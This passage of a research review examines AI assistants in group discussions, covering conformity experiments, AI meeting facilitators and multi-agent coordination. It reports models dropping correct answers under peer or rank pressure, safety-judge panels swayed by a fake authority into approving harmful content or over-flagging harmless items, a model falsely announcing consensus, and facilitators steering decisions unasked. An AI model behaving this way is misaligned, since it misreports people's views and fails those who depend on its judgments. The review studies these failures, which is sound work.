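GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best average at 90.5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 87.0. Conflict between users lowered nearly every model's instruction-following score. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% when requests were compatible to 86.8% when they clashed, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%.

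Meeting coordination is the task most relevant to a group that wants all its members heard. To find out why it was so hard, Yang and colleagues reran it with a single organiser who used everyone's calendars to answer on their behalf. The participants and their constraints stayed the same, but success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for all four models compared. Keeping track of several people was therefore difficult in itself. In one failed case, Llama-3-70B announced a consensus although a participant had explicitly stated a conflict, which is much the same error as in the clinic's recap.

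### Obeying the manager and believing the manager

MUSES-Bench marks a model correct for obeying a chief executive over an engineer when their instructions conflict. Yang and colleagues call this hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and warn that relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power. A high score shows that a model can follow a chain of command, but not how it would treat the engineer's opinion in a summary.

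Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on who gives it. If the clinic's manager has the authority to set the date, the assistant can put the first of the month in the calendar without judging whether the date is wise. A factual claim deserves belief only if the speaker is in a position to know, and the receptionist, who deals with the reminders, may know more about them than the manager does. Each person is the best source on their own preferences. A person's rank can therefore determine what the assistant does, but not what is true or what other people think.

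Real sentences often mix instructions with claims. "Put down that everyone's happy with the first" tells the assistant what to record, but it also makes a claim about four other people. The assistant could follow the manager's decision and still write "The manager set the date for the first" instead of "Everyone agreed". Senior people's opinions often deserve more weight because they have more experience, but that experience won't cover every subject on which the manager speaks.

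To help distinguish formal authority from mere status, Yang and colleagues ran a check in which the person with the most junior job title usually had the highest authority. They told the model that authority followed responsibility for the task. Three of the four models did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 70.3% to 63.6%, so it was partly relying on job titles even after being explicitly told not to.

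Other experiments have tested whether rank changes a model's answers to factual questions. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer questions alone and then again after reading replies from six simulated peers. When the peers were split, models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers if no peer was labelled with a rank, and 20.6% if one was labelled as, say, a team leader. Adding more labels had a larger effect, about 30 percentage points, whether the labelled peers were right or wrong. However, each extra label also added another peer to the labelled side, so the larger effect reflects both rank and the number of peers on that side.

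The effect of a single senior voice depends heavily on the model. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six open models to judge whether content was safe, then added a statement from a supposed senior authority that harmful content was fine. Qwen2.5-7B changed 99.4% of its correct verdicts, Llama-3.1-8B changed 75.8%, and two other models changed none. PsyPost describes similar work with pictures of lines, in which models adopted wrong answers more often when the answers were attributed to "scientists" or "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots". A developer has to test a model to know whether rank affects its answers.

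### How far a majority moves a model

Most research on whether models follow majorities adapts Asch's experiment. Researchers ask a model a question, show it other people's supposed answers and ask again. Model conformity means shifting towards an answer because others in the input gave it.

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) built an early large test, BenchForm, from 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. They tested 11 models, each with six simulated peers. In one version, the peers simply gave a wrong answer. In the "Trust" version, they answered several questions correctly before giving a wrong answer, and in the "Doubt" version, they answered several wrongly before giving the right one. Of the answers they had got right alone, the largest models of five families abandoned an average of 23.5% in the first version, 31.3% in the Trust version and 47.2% in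 the Doubt version.

In the Doubt version of BenchForm, a majority with a bad record gives the correct answer in the last round. Llama3-70B was more likely to drop its own correct answer after a larger majority had given the same one. It did so 69.9% of the time with a majority of six and 32.6% with a majority of three. BenchForm calls these figures conformity rates, but here they measure how often the model moved away from the majority, so they don't show it following large crowds into error.

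Hussain and Nielbo (2026) ran a more direct test on 23 open models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. The questions came from MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA (hard science) and SimpleQA (factual questions without answer options). The table shows how often models gave up a correct answer for their peers' wrong one.

| What the model saw | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
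|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority with one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Unanimous wrong group | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, with peers stating certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Lucky guesses explain part of this, since a model is more likely to abandon an answer it guessed. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that models had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, models still abandoned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

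In the row on certainty, which is relevant to the loudest member, peers who said they were certain persuaded models less than peers who simply stated an answer, on all three sets of questions. Qu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models did follow confident peers, so wording and setting probably matter. All these experiments also increase pressure by adding people. None has one person repeat a point, as a dominant participant often does, so they don't show whether a model would count ten repetitions as ten pieces of evidence.

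Newer models also move towards the majority. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5, Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 families. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. One sentence was about a boy who was "usually" something around his classmates. The researchers then gave the model a choice of words and told it that other participants had all picked the one it used less often.

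When the group used a word that the model often chose on its own, one other participant raised that word's share of the model's answers by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. With ten participants, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A word that the model had never produced gained 30 points if it was close in meaning to the model's favourite and nothing if it was distant. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou conclude that a series of small, plausible steps could move a model further than one large demand. In a recap, for example, "objected" might become "raised a concern" and then "commented", though nobody has tested this.

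### Making a model more stubborn has a cost

A model should change its answer when it is wrong and the group is right, so Qu and colleagues compared harmful changes with helpful ones. Their baseline was a divided group, with three peers giving the right answer and three giving different wrong ones. Replacing this group with six wrong peers raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 62.9%. Replacing it with six correct peers raised the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%, a much smaller increase.

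The questions that models got wrong were probably harder, which Qu and colleagues suggest may explain part of the gap. However, a model can adopt an answer that six peers have given without solving the question. The models also differed widely. Qwen2.5-7B went along with nearly any unanimous group, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% and corrected only 5.0%.

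Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions meant to make models think for themselves. Every instruction that made models better at keeping right answers also made them worse at accepting corrections. Asking a model to reflect, for example, raised the share of correct MMLU answers it kept by 7.9 percentage points but lowered the share of corrections it accepted by 15.3 points. An instruction can make a model favour its own answer or the group's, but it gives the model no information about which is right.

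Working through the problem before answering can help a model tell right peers from wrong ones. On the MMLU subjects where models could reliably derive the answer, step-by-step reasoning improved resistance to wrong peers by 7.2 points and acceptance of right ones by 9.6. On GPQA and SimpleQA, it did not improve both. Many disputes in meetings resemble SimpleQA questions because they depend on facts an assistant can't work out by reasoning, such as whether a clinic's new software sends reminders.

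### What one ally changes

Asch found that one ally cut people's errors to about a quarter of the usual level. Models benefited less in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, where a single correct dissenter reduced conformity by about a third on MMLU (7.5 percentage points) and by less than a quarter on SimpleQA (16 points). They attribute the improvement to the content of the dissenter's answer rather than to the break in unanimity.

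This is relevant to the receptionist because a model reading the transcript would see her as the lone dissenter. The experiment suggests that a single objection can make the model less likely to go along with the others, but that the majority will often still prevail.

In one case from the Trust version of BenchForm, Qwen2-72B abandoned more of its right answers when one of its six peers also gave the right answer (39.9%) than when all six were wrong (about 30%). That peer had answered the earlier questions wrongly, though, so the model had some reason to discount its answer.

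Whether an ally helps can also depend on who it is. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models wrong answers from seven peers and told the models which peers belonged to their own group. Some groups were real, such as AI systems and humans, and others were arbitrary, such as blue and green. Without group labels, models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. With labels, the averages were as follows:

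| Who formed the wrong majority | No ally | Correct ally from the model's own group | Correct ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made no significant difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, a correct answer from an outsider pushed the model further towards the wrong one. The differences are a few percentage points, but the blue and green labels carry no information about who is right, so any effect they have is an error. Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group membership.

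The comparison between AI and human peers matters more for an assistant serving people. Models followed a wrong majority 17.4% of the time when its members were labelled as AI assistants and 11.8% of the time when they were labelled as humans. The rate for humans did not differ significantly from the rate without labels. If several AI agents sit in the same meeting, their agreement could influence the assistant more than the same agreement among human colleagues.

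### Agreement when nothing is correct

Many group decisions have no right answer, so a model that follows the majority in one of these cannot be correcting a mistake. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) told six models that they were attending a meeting of 20 people to choose a fruit to display in a room. Each model received a private preference, say for an apple, heard that several colleagues preferred a banana, and then voted.

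Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the ballot carried their names than when it was secret. Five did so more often when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the review. In people, psychologists would call this normative influence, which means conforming to gain acceptance or avoid conflict. A model has no career to protect, but it may be reproducing how people behave in such stories.

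Bito and colleagues also gave the models a history in which other participants had repeatedly endorsed one speaker. Four of the six models then agreed with that speaker more often about the fruit. In a group chat, earlier endorsements of one member could therefore influence how an assistant treats that member's next suggestion, even on an unrelated subject.

Groups of models can reach agreement with no pressure. PsyPost reports an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues in which 50 copies of a model each started with one of two random letters, saw everyone else's current choice and chose again. Groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always became unanimous, while groups of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. In follow-up work, a few agents that kept backing one position brought the whole group to it, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed those agents. Unanimity among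 several AI agents is therefore poor evidence that an option is better.

### Why a panel of models may not help

A developer who distrusts one model might ask several to check a recap and take a majority vote. This works if the models make different mistakes. Hu and Qu examined what happens when all the models read the same misleading message first. Six open models judged whether each item in a mix of harmless and harmful ones was safe, and the panel flagged an item if at least four called it unsafe.

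When six simulated peers were present but abstained, the average model wrongly flagged 56.5% of harmless items and the panel flagged 43%. When the peers all called the items unsafe, the average model's rate rose to 87.5% and the panel's to 100%. One item was a request for the best way to gut a fish. All six models had called it safe when they answered alone, and all changed their verdict.

The main damage came before the vote, when the message made each model less accurate. If every model wrongly flags a harmless item with probability *p*, and they err independently, the chance that at least four of the six do so is

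15*p*⁴(1 − *p*)² + 6*p*⁵(1 − *p*) + *p*⁶

This is about 47% when *p* is 0.565 and about 97% when *p* is 0.875. Hu and Qu used each model's own error rate and got 43.9% and 100%, almost exactly what they observed. Voting makes errors more likely once members are wrong often enough, as Condorcet's jury theorem predicts.

The models were also far easier to push towards caution, adopting a suggestion to flag an item 75.3% of the time and a suggestion to clear it 16.8% of the time. If an assistant screens a group's messages, several members who denounce an unpopular but harmless comment might get it removed more easily than its defenders could get it restored. Hu and Qu recommend considering panels in which each model works from a separate context, so that one message can't reach them all. For a recap, one model could list objections from the raw transcript before any model reads a summary of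 what the group agreed.

### From simulated peers to real colleagues

Nearly all the peers in these experiments are lines of text or other AI agents. They state an answer in a sentence, rarely explain it, and never react to the model's reply. Real colleagues, by contrast, hedge, change the subject, make jokes and refer to last week's meeting. Many of the models tested are also small or old, and the choice of model matters. In Hu and Qu's shorter test of four OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini changed between 8% and 20% of its correct verdicts on harmless items, depending on the dataset, while the later GPT-5.4 mini changed between 12% and 58%.

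The experiments also differ from an assistant's usual work in that they ask the model to answer a question or vote as a member of the group, whereas a meeting assistant mostly reports what other people said. A model could abandon its own answer under pressure and still record a dissenter's words accurately. It could also keep its answers to factual questions under pressure but leave the dissenter out of a recap because there is room for only three points. The conformity results are a reason to suspect bias in summaries, but they do not measure it.

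### When following the majority is sound

Following a majority can be the right thing to do. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model working alone is right 80% of the time. Four people, each right 60% of the time, independently give the other answer. The odds that the model is right start at 4 to 1, and each opponent multiplies them by 0.4/0.6:

4 × (0.4/0.6)⁴ ≈ 0.79

That makes the model's answer about 44% likely to be right, so it should switch. If three of the four copied the first, there is only one independent judgement against it. The odds that the model is right are then 4 × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 2.7, a probability of about 73%, so it should keep its answer. Having one person independently agree with the model also matters a good deal. With three people against the model and one for it, its answer is 64% likely to be right.

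Some model behaviour fits this reasoning. Hussain and Nielbo found that models conformed most on the subjects they knew least about, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across 57 MMLU subjects. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's tests, models accepted a plausible word from the group but rejected a far-fetched one. The influence of blue and green labels or of a performance review doesn't fit this reasoning.

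The calculation also depends on how reliable each person is and who formed a view independently, which a transcript seldom shows. In the clinic's meeting, four people agreed to the date. Their agreement was good evidence that the date suited them, but it wasn't evidence about the software because none of them had checked the reminders.

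## Evening out who takes part in the discussion

Nobody at the clinic's meeting asked the receptionist what else the old software did for patients. An AI facilitator could have asked her, and could also have noticed that she had spoken only once in an hour. Researchers have tested drawing out quiet people more thoroughly than any other facilitation job. The two largest experiments had conflicting results on whether it works, and the likely reasons are useful to anyone designing a facilitator.

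### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay and colleagues gave the city task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. In this task, five people must pool their facts to see that Eldoron is the best host. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat. The researchers randomly gave groups no help, a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator or an AI facilitator running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Both kinds of facilitator had the same instructions to make sure that everyone was heard from and shared what they knew, and then to keep track of the pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. The human facilitators were ordinary recruits, so a professional, who typically charges $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States, might have done better.

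The reminder and the human facilitators did not significantly change how many facts came up. Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups did, without sending more messages. With the AI facilitator, the least forthcoming member of each group contributed more new facts than in unaided groups, while the most forthcoming member contributed about the same number.

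Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 47% of groups with a human facilitator, 44% of groups with the reminder and 39% of unaided groups. The evidence for this result is weaker than for the number of facts, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and differences this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

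The extra facts did not improve the decisions. Eldoron was chosen by 23% of the groups with an AI facilitator and 31% of the unaided groups, a difference that could easily be chance. If groups had added up the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% of the AI-facilitated groups would have chosen Eldoron, so many had enough information on the screen and still picked another city. Facts about Myloria, which everyone had favoured at the start, were almost twice as strongly associated with the final choice as facts about Eldoron.

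So even if a facilitator got the receptionist to explain the reminders, her four colleagues might still like the date and give her explanation little weight. Alsobay and colleagues suggest alternating between collecting facts and evaluating them, or having people rank the options before they decide, but they have not tested either idea.

### Feeling included

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked groups of three to divide a real donation budget of $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute text discussions, each about three of the charities. Every member proposed a split before and after each discussion. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over where the money went.

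The first of two studies, with 204 people, compared three models that had only a brief instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. The second, with 675 people, compared no facilitator with two styles of facilitation by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The summarising facilitator recapped people's views and pointed out where they agreed or differed. The questioning facilitator watched for six problems, such as hasty agreement or one person staying quiet, and asked questions when it found one. Every group in the second study tried all three conditions.

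Most people preferred having a facilitator. In explaining why, 90 of those who chose the summarising style and 106 of those who chose the questioning style mentioned inclusivity, for example that it "made sure everyone was heard". But the transcripts show no consistent change in how evenly people took turns. The variance in the number of turns within a group averaged 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising one and 2.14 with the questioning one, differences within the margin of error. The three members together also sent slightly fewer messages with a facilitator, 14 instead of 15.

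Parisi and colleagues call this "an illusion of inclusion", but their survey only partly supports the idea that people felt more included. Participants mentioned feeling included when they gave reasons for their preferences, but their ratings of how far they had felt heard, taken right after each discussion, were no higher with a facilitator. The average was 4.4 out of 5 with either kind of facilitator and 4.5 without one, which left little room for it to rise.

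The feeling may also be partly accurate. Someone who speaks three times and then sees their point in the facilitator's recap has been heard more than someone whose three messages got no reply, yet both have the same turn count. Parisi and colleagues recommend measuring whether others take up what a person says as well as how much that person talks.

### Why participation rose in one experiment only

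The two experiments differed in many ways besides the facilitator.

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Parisi and colleagues, second study |
|---|---|---|
| People in each group | 5 | 3 |
| Time to talk | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| What members knew | Each had facts that some others lacked | All saw the same descriptions of the charities |
| Instructions about participation | Hear from everyone, as the first duty | None for the summarising facilitator; one of six problems for the questioning one |
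| Facilitator's messages | About 0.7 a minute | About 0.8 to 0.9 a minute |
| Measure of participation | Whether each member added a new fact | How unevenly members took turns |
| Result | 61% of groups, against 39% unaided | No consistent change |

The measures could give different results even for the same discussion. If someone sends five messages of small talk and then shares a fact in the sixth, the balance of turns hardly changes, but the first measure may change from a failure to a success.

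The groups of three also had less inequality to remove. Their average variance of 2.2 is roughly that of a group whose members take six, six and three turns, and it is hard to go unnoticed in a chat with two other people. Of the groups of five without help, 61% had at least one member who added nothing new. Those members also held facts that nobody else could supply, so a facilitator could ask them for specific information, whereas a quiet person in the charity task might have just agreed with the others.

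The instructions probably mattered too. The questioning facilitator was told to "wait a bit" when one person stayed quiet and then gently make room for them, which uses up much of a five-minute discussion. It chose to invite a quiet member 252 times in 225 discussions, about once per discussion, and it did not post a message every time it chose a strategy. More than twice as often, it diagnosed a group as agreeing too quickly or without giving reasons.

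Naming people is a less certain explanation. The AI facilitator in the city task named people constantly, but facilitators also do so in the sample transcripts from the charity task, and Parisi and colleagues don't report how often this happened overall. Talking more often cannot be the explanation, because the facilitators in the charity task posted slightly more messages per minute. No experiment has varied group size, time and instructions one at a time, so their separate effects remain unknown. The safest approach for a designer is to make hearing from everyone the assistant's explicit first priority and to have it ask people what they know.

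### What to monitor

An assistant can only draw out people it knows are present. A member who never types does not appear in the transcript, so a model that reads only the transcript cannot notice their silence. The facilitator in the city task received a list of everyone present each time it prepared a message, along with the time left and the full timestamped conversation.

This design may not suit a long meeting, particularly if people are speaking aloud and expect quick replies. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a voice agent for video calls that kept only the last ten turns word for word, plus a running summary of everything earlier. If the clinic's assistant worked this way, the receptionist's warning would soon appear only in the summary, or be lost entirely. Ordinary software can keep a separate record of how often each person has spoken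 and which remarks got no reply, and give that record to the model every time it runs.

Tracking who gets a reply matters as much as counting turns. An assistant that only counted turns would have prompted the receptionist to speak again, but she had already said the important thing and needed someone to answer her. Asking the manager "Has anyone checked whether the new software sends those reminders?" would have helped her more than asking whether she had anything to add.

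### When to speak

The simplest rule for when a facilitator should post is a timer. The facilitator in the city task posted every 90 seconds unless the last message was its own or the group had not yet started. A timer guarantees that a quiet member gets several prompts, however busy the conversation is. But it also interrupts people at random points in their reasoning, and some participants complained that the messages were repetitive and that they felt rushed.

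The alternative is to let the model decide when to speak. Parisi and colleagues told their facilitators to speak rarely, to wait for three to five messages from participants, and to stay silent if unsure. Even so, participants' most common complaint about the summarising facilitator, made in 71 comments, was that it should interrupt less, while in 39 comments they asked it to offer more guidance. Groups evidently differ in how much help they want, and people who cared more about the outcome were less likely to prefer no facilitator.

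Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had a model learn the timing from logged discussions. They first recorded 432 conversations, in which groups of three debated policy, negotiated over money or chose a charity with the help of an AI facilitator that followed hand-written instructions. The learning then worked in a cycle:

1. One model read transcripts alongside participants' feedback and the outcomes, and drew lessons from them.
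2. A second model turned the lessons into rules in a playbook, which began empty.
3. At chosen moments in other recorded conversations, the facilitator produced one response using the new playbook and one using the previous version. A third model picked the better response without knowing which was which.
4. The system kept rules that had helped, dropped rules that had repeatedly done harm, and used the failures as lessons for the next cycle.

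The final playbook had 53 rules, and many of the most successful ones were about when the facilitator should stay silent. Under these rules, the facilitator should stay quiet during a rapid exchange, leave people time to answer another member's question, and wait longer after a controversial claim. When the facilitator did speak, it was preferably to ask one person one question or to give quieter members specific invitations to contribute.

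Liu and colleagues then used the playbook in 462 live conversations with new participants. The facilitator using it sent 25% fewer messages and 29% fewer words than the one with hand-written instructions. People reported less friction and anger (1.42 out of 5, compared with 1.60) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking (4.69, compared with 4.63). Their sense of being heard was 0.05 points higher, which could be due to chance. The two sets of conversations took place at different times with different people, who were not randomly assigned, so the playbook may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

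Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings of how safe and comfortable they felt, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a more equitable experience. They do not report how evenly people spoke, and the average number of messages per participant did not rise. The playbook also sometimes accepted a quick agreement that the judging model would have questioned. This weakness matters for dissenters because a meeting in which the receptionist gives in to save time looks like a quick agreement. A facilitator could follow the playbook's restraint during the discussion but still schedule one check before the group commits itself, to ask whether anything remains unanswered.

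### Naming people, in public or in private

In the city task, the AI facilitator addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, often to say that the group had not heard from them yet. Human facilitators did so in 25% of their messages, and almost a quarter of these facilitators never did. Alsobay and colleagues think this directness may be one reason the AI drew out more facts, though they did not test a version that named nobody.

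Participants disagreed about being named. One wrote that it "reminded me to start sharing more", while another felt pressured and singled out. Participants rated the AI higher than the human facilitators for getting people to share information and for summarising it, but also found it more distracting.

A public question can put a junior employee in a difficult position, and its wording makes a large difference. Suppose a manager wants to replace the office's software on the first of the month. If the assistant asks the receptionist, "Do you agree with the first of the month?", she would have to contradict her manager in front of three colleagues to object. The assistant could instead ask, "What does the old software do that we'd need to replace?" She can answer that from what she knows and leave the others to draw the conclusion.

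*Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), by Mo Houtti and colleagues, proposes that AI agents trying to make meetings more inclusive should first observe, then ask, and only then intervene. Asking first is valuable because a quiet member may be taking the minutes, may be on a noisy train, or may have nothing to add. An agent that doesn't ask may try to fix a problem that doesn't exist.

Houtti and colleagues' work also gives a reason to be careful when giving feedback to people who talk too much. As Alsobay and colleagues summarise it, people who feel uncomfortable about an AI facilitator's critical feedback may rationalise it away or dismiss it. A manager who is publicly told that they are dominating the meeting might do the same, and might also pay less attention to the assistant's later messages.

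The assistant could avoid the embarrassment by messaging people privately. It could tell the manager that two colleagues have not spoken, or ask the receptionist whether she would like the group to return to the reminders. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that private prompts could also reduce distraction, although their own facilitator always wrote to the whole group.

One drawback of private questions is that they are easier to ignore than public ones, which create some pressure to contribute. Another is that the group cannot see whom the assistant is helping. One participant in Liu and colleagues' research complained that the facilitator with hand-written instructions followed up with only one or two people. Nobody could have noticed this if the facilitator had sent the questions privately. An assistant could reduce this problem by telling the group at the start that it will write to everyone,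 and then doing so.

### When the assistant talks most

The AI facilitator in the city task wrote messages averaging 79 words, while the human facilitators averaged 9. An average reader would need more than two minutes of a ten-minute discussion to read seven such AI messages, which total about 550 words. The model wrote at this length despite instructions to be as concise as possible, so a designer who wants short messages would do better to enforce a length limit in the software.

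In the first study of the charity task, where the instructions said nothing about length, facilitators running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini wrote 82% and 85% of all the words in the discussion, and Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote 65%. In the second study, asking facilitators for one to three sentences reduced the share to 59% for the summarising facilitator and 48% for the questioning one. An equal share among three people and a facilitator would be 25%, so even the briefest facilitator wrote nearly twice that.

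People preferred the Gemini and GPT facilitators to Haiku, although they sent slightly more messages themselves in groups with Haiku. Developers who choose a facilitator by its approval ratings may well pick one that leaves people less room to speak.

Facilitators tend to ask questions, but an AI that joins as a teammate also offers opinions and can take up even more of the conversation. In the experiment by Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, the AI teammate talked more than the students in every team. The researchers compared these teams with teams that had no AI, using Group Communication Analysis, which uses the wording of messages to measure how closely each one responds to earlier ones and how much new content it adds.

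The finding that the two students became less responsive to each other is more worrying than the amount of AI text. If one student raises a doubt and the other replies to the AI, the doubt is passed over, as the receptionist's warning was. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, since answering a third party leaves the students less time to answer each other. The experiment was also small and short, so the size of the effect in an ordinary team is unknown.

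Like the Gemini model in that experiment, GPT-4 was talkative as a teammate in an earlier experiment from the same university by Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025). It often took a dominant, guiding role and wrote wordy, repetitive messages.

An assistant can also influence the words people use with each other. Riedl (2024) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed how team members talked to each other. Using the same names for things makes it easier for a group to focus on the same points, which is usually helpful. But if the clinic's assistant calls the missing reminders "a timing concern", the receptionist's colleagues may start to think of them that way.

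### Where the assistant sits

The layout of the screen affects how much influence an assistant has. Johnson and colleagues put their voice agent, Lisa, into video calls with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. Lisa had a hidden preference on each topic and instructions to nudge the pair towards it. Every pair tried three arrangements:

- **At the table:** Lisa appeared beside the two people at the same size and could speak whenever they paused for three seconds.
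- **At the edge:** Lisa appeared smaller, outside the circle, and could only raise a hand until someone invited it in.
- **In private rooms:** Lisa was absent from the main call, and each person could leave to consult it alone.

When Lisa was in the shared space, pairs cooperated more and examined its suggestions more critically. But they also felt it would be rude not to respond, which gave it more chances to influence them. In private rooms, each person could choose which of Lisa's ideas to bring back. But the discussions became more competitive because people used the agent to strengthen their own positions, and they did not notice it persuading them because it seemed to confirm what they already thought.

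A pair has no majority unless the agent takes a side, so this study shows how an assistant gains influence but not what a lone dissenter would experience. The arrangement at the edge looks attractive for a facilitator because it gives people control over a talkative assistant. Johnson and colleagues gave both people the button to invite the assistant in. The arrangement would work badly if only the manager had it, since the manager could then keep the assistant out when someone else needed it.

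### How neutral facilitators moved money

A facilitator with no opinion of its own can still change what a group decides, which researchers call steering. In the charity task, the facilitators did not significantly change how closely people agreed, but they did change where some of the money went. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one.

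Parisi and colleagues did not set out to test this, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the shifts. With nine charities and two facilitators, they had 18 comparisons, and about one would be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. But shifts this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

Parisi and colleagues conclude from the transcripts that the facilitators often restated the splits people proposed, including unusual ones, which turned a passing suggestion into a number for everyone else to react to. In one discussion about two animal charities and one for orphans, a participant suggested giving the animal charities 50% each and the orphans nothing, but added, "I can definitely change". The facilitator restated the split, another member moved towards it, and the facilitator then proposed it to the group. All three had agreed to it within a minute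 and a half of the first suggestion. However, the facilitator had also asked whether anyone wanted to keep some money for the orphans, and all three people favoured animals from the start, so they might have agreed on the same split anyway.

Some facilitators even proposed splits themselves. One running on GPT-5 mini opened a discussion by listing three, and a participant simply replied "option b". The instructions had included an example of a split but had not asked the model to suggest any.

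Restating proposals is a plausible but unproven cause of the shifts. It does not explain why the women's charity lost money, and no group had a facilitator that was forbidden to repeat figures. This kind of steering is also hard for a group to detect, because people see only their own discussion and cannot compare it with a version without the facilitator.

This creates a problem for an assistant meant to protect minority views, because it might restate a lone proposal to get it a hearing. The danger comes from restating some proposals and not others, so a facilitator could wait until everyone has posted a figure and then list all the figures together, with names and in a fixed order. Several of the rules that Liu and colleagues' system learned also favour questions over numerical templates that could anchor a decision. In the clinic, asking "So does the first of the month work for everyone?"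 would make the manager's proposal the default. The assistant could avoid this by asking "Which dates have people suggested, and what would have to be ready by then?"

### One shared assistant or one for each person

Everything so far is based on one assistant serving the whole group. Microsoft's Facilitator works this way in meetings, while Slackbot serves each employee separately. Simulations suggest that personal assistants often fail to protect individual requests, even though they could speak up for quiet people who would rather not do so themselves.

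*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios and up to five recent models. The agents shared something scarce, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order, so they could not give every user everything they wanted. Teams whose agents could message each other did worse overall than the single agent in all four types of task.

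The task most relevant to protecting a minority involved group orders and bookings. One user in each group of 4, 8 or 16 made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of a medication schedule. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The request usually got lost after it was sent to the agent that finalised the order or booking. Depending on the model, someone had sent that agent the request in 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, but the agent could see the message when it made the final decision in only 47% to 67% of cases. It followed the request 56% to 68% of the time when it could see the message, and 19% to 36% of the time when it could not. Agents also edited each other's entries, and at least one such edit went against the user's request in 65% to 77% of team runs.

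Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that no agent could finalise an order while it had unread messages. Claude Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns without the rule. Letting only one agent finalise the order made almost no difference. A meeting assistant could similarly refuse to record a decision until it has processed every message and listed every unanswered objection.

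Participation can also become unequal among the agents themselves. When researchers had agents share a computing budget, 66% of the Claude Sonnet 5 agents in teams of four acted at least once, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. A person whose agent never acts is in the same position as someone who never speaks, but may believe the agent is taking care of things.

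The problem from the city task recurred in a simulated clinic, where patients' agents competed for appointments. Some urgent patients gave the reasons for their urgency over several calls, and teams of Claude Opus 5 agents failed to book many of them in time. In 80% of those failures, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. More specific instructions, such as telling agents to book an urgent patient before ending the call, raised the teams' success across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The single agent, which did not receive the extra instructions, scored 84.3%. Separate agents can therefore work well when the designer knows in advance what should take priority, which is seldom true of an open discussion.

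All of this took place in simulations, and the agents carried out tasks for their users instead of helping people talk to each other. A single shared assistant also has disadvantages. It has to keep track of several people at once, which the models tested by Yang and colleagues had difficulty doing. If it favours the manager, the whole group is affected, and there is no other assistant to object. Yet five personal assistants might not object either, since Soffer and colleagues found that models follow a wrong majority more readily when that majority is made up of AI assistants.

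For a group the size of the clinic's, the evidence favours one shared assistant that everyone can also message privately. It would receive everyone's requests and could still take a question from someone who did not want to raise it aloud. But nobody has compared this arrangement with personal assistants in a live discussion among people. The private channel is also useful only if the assistant can pass on what people write there without exposing them.

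## Getting dissent into the discussion

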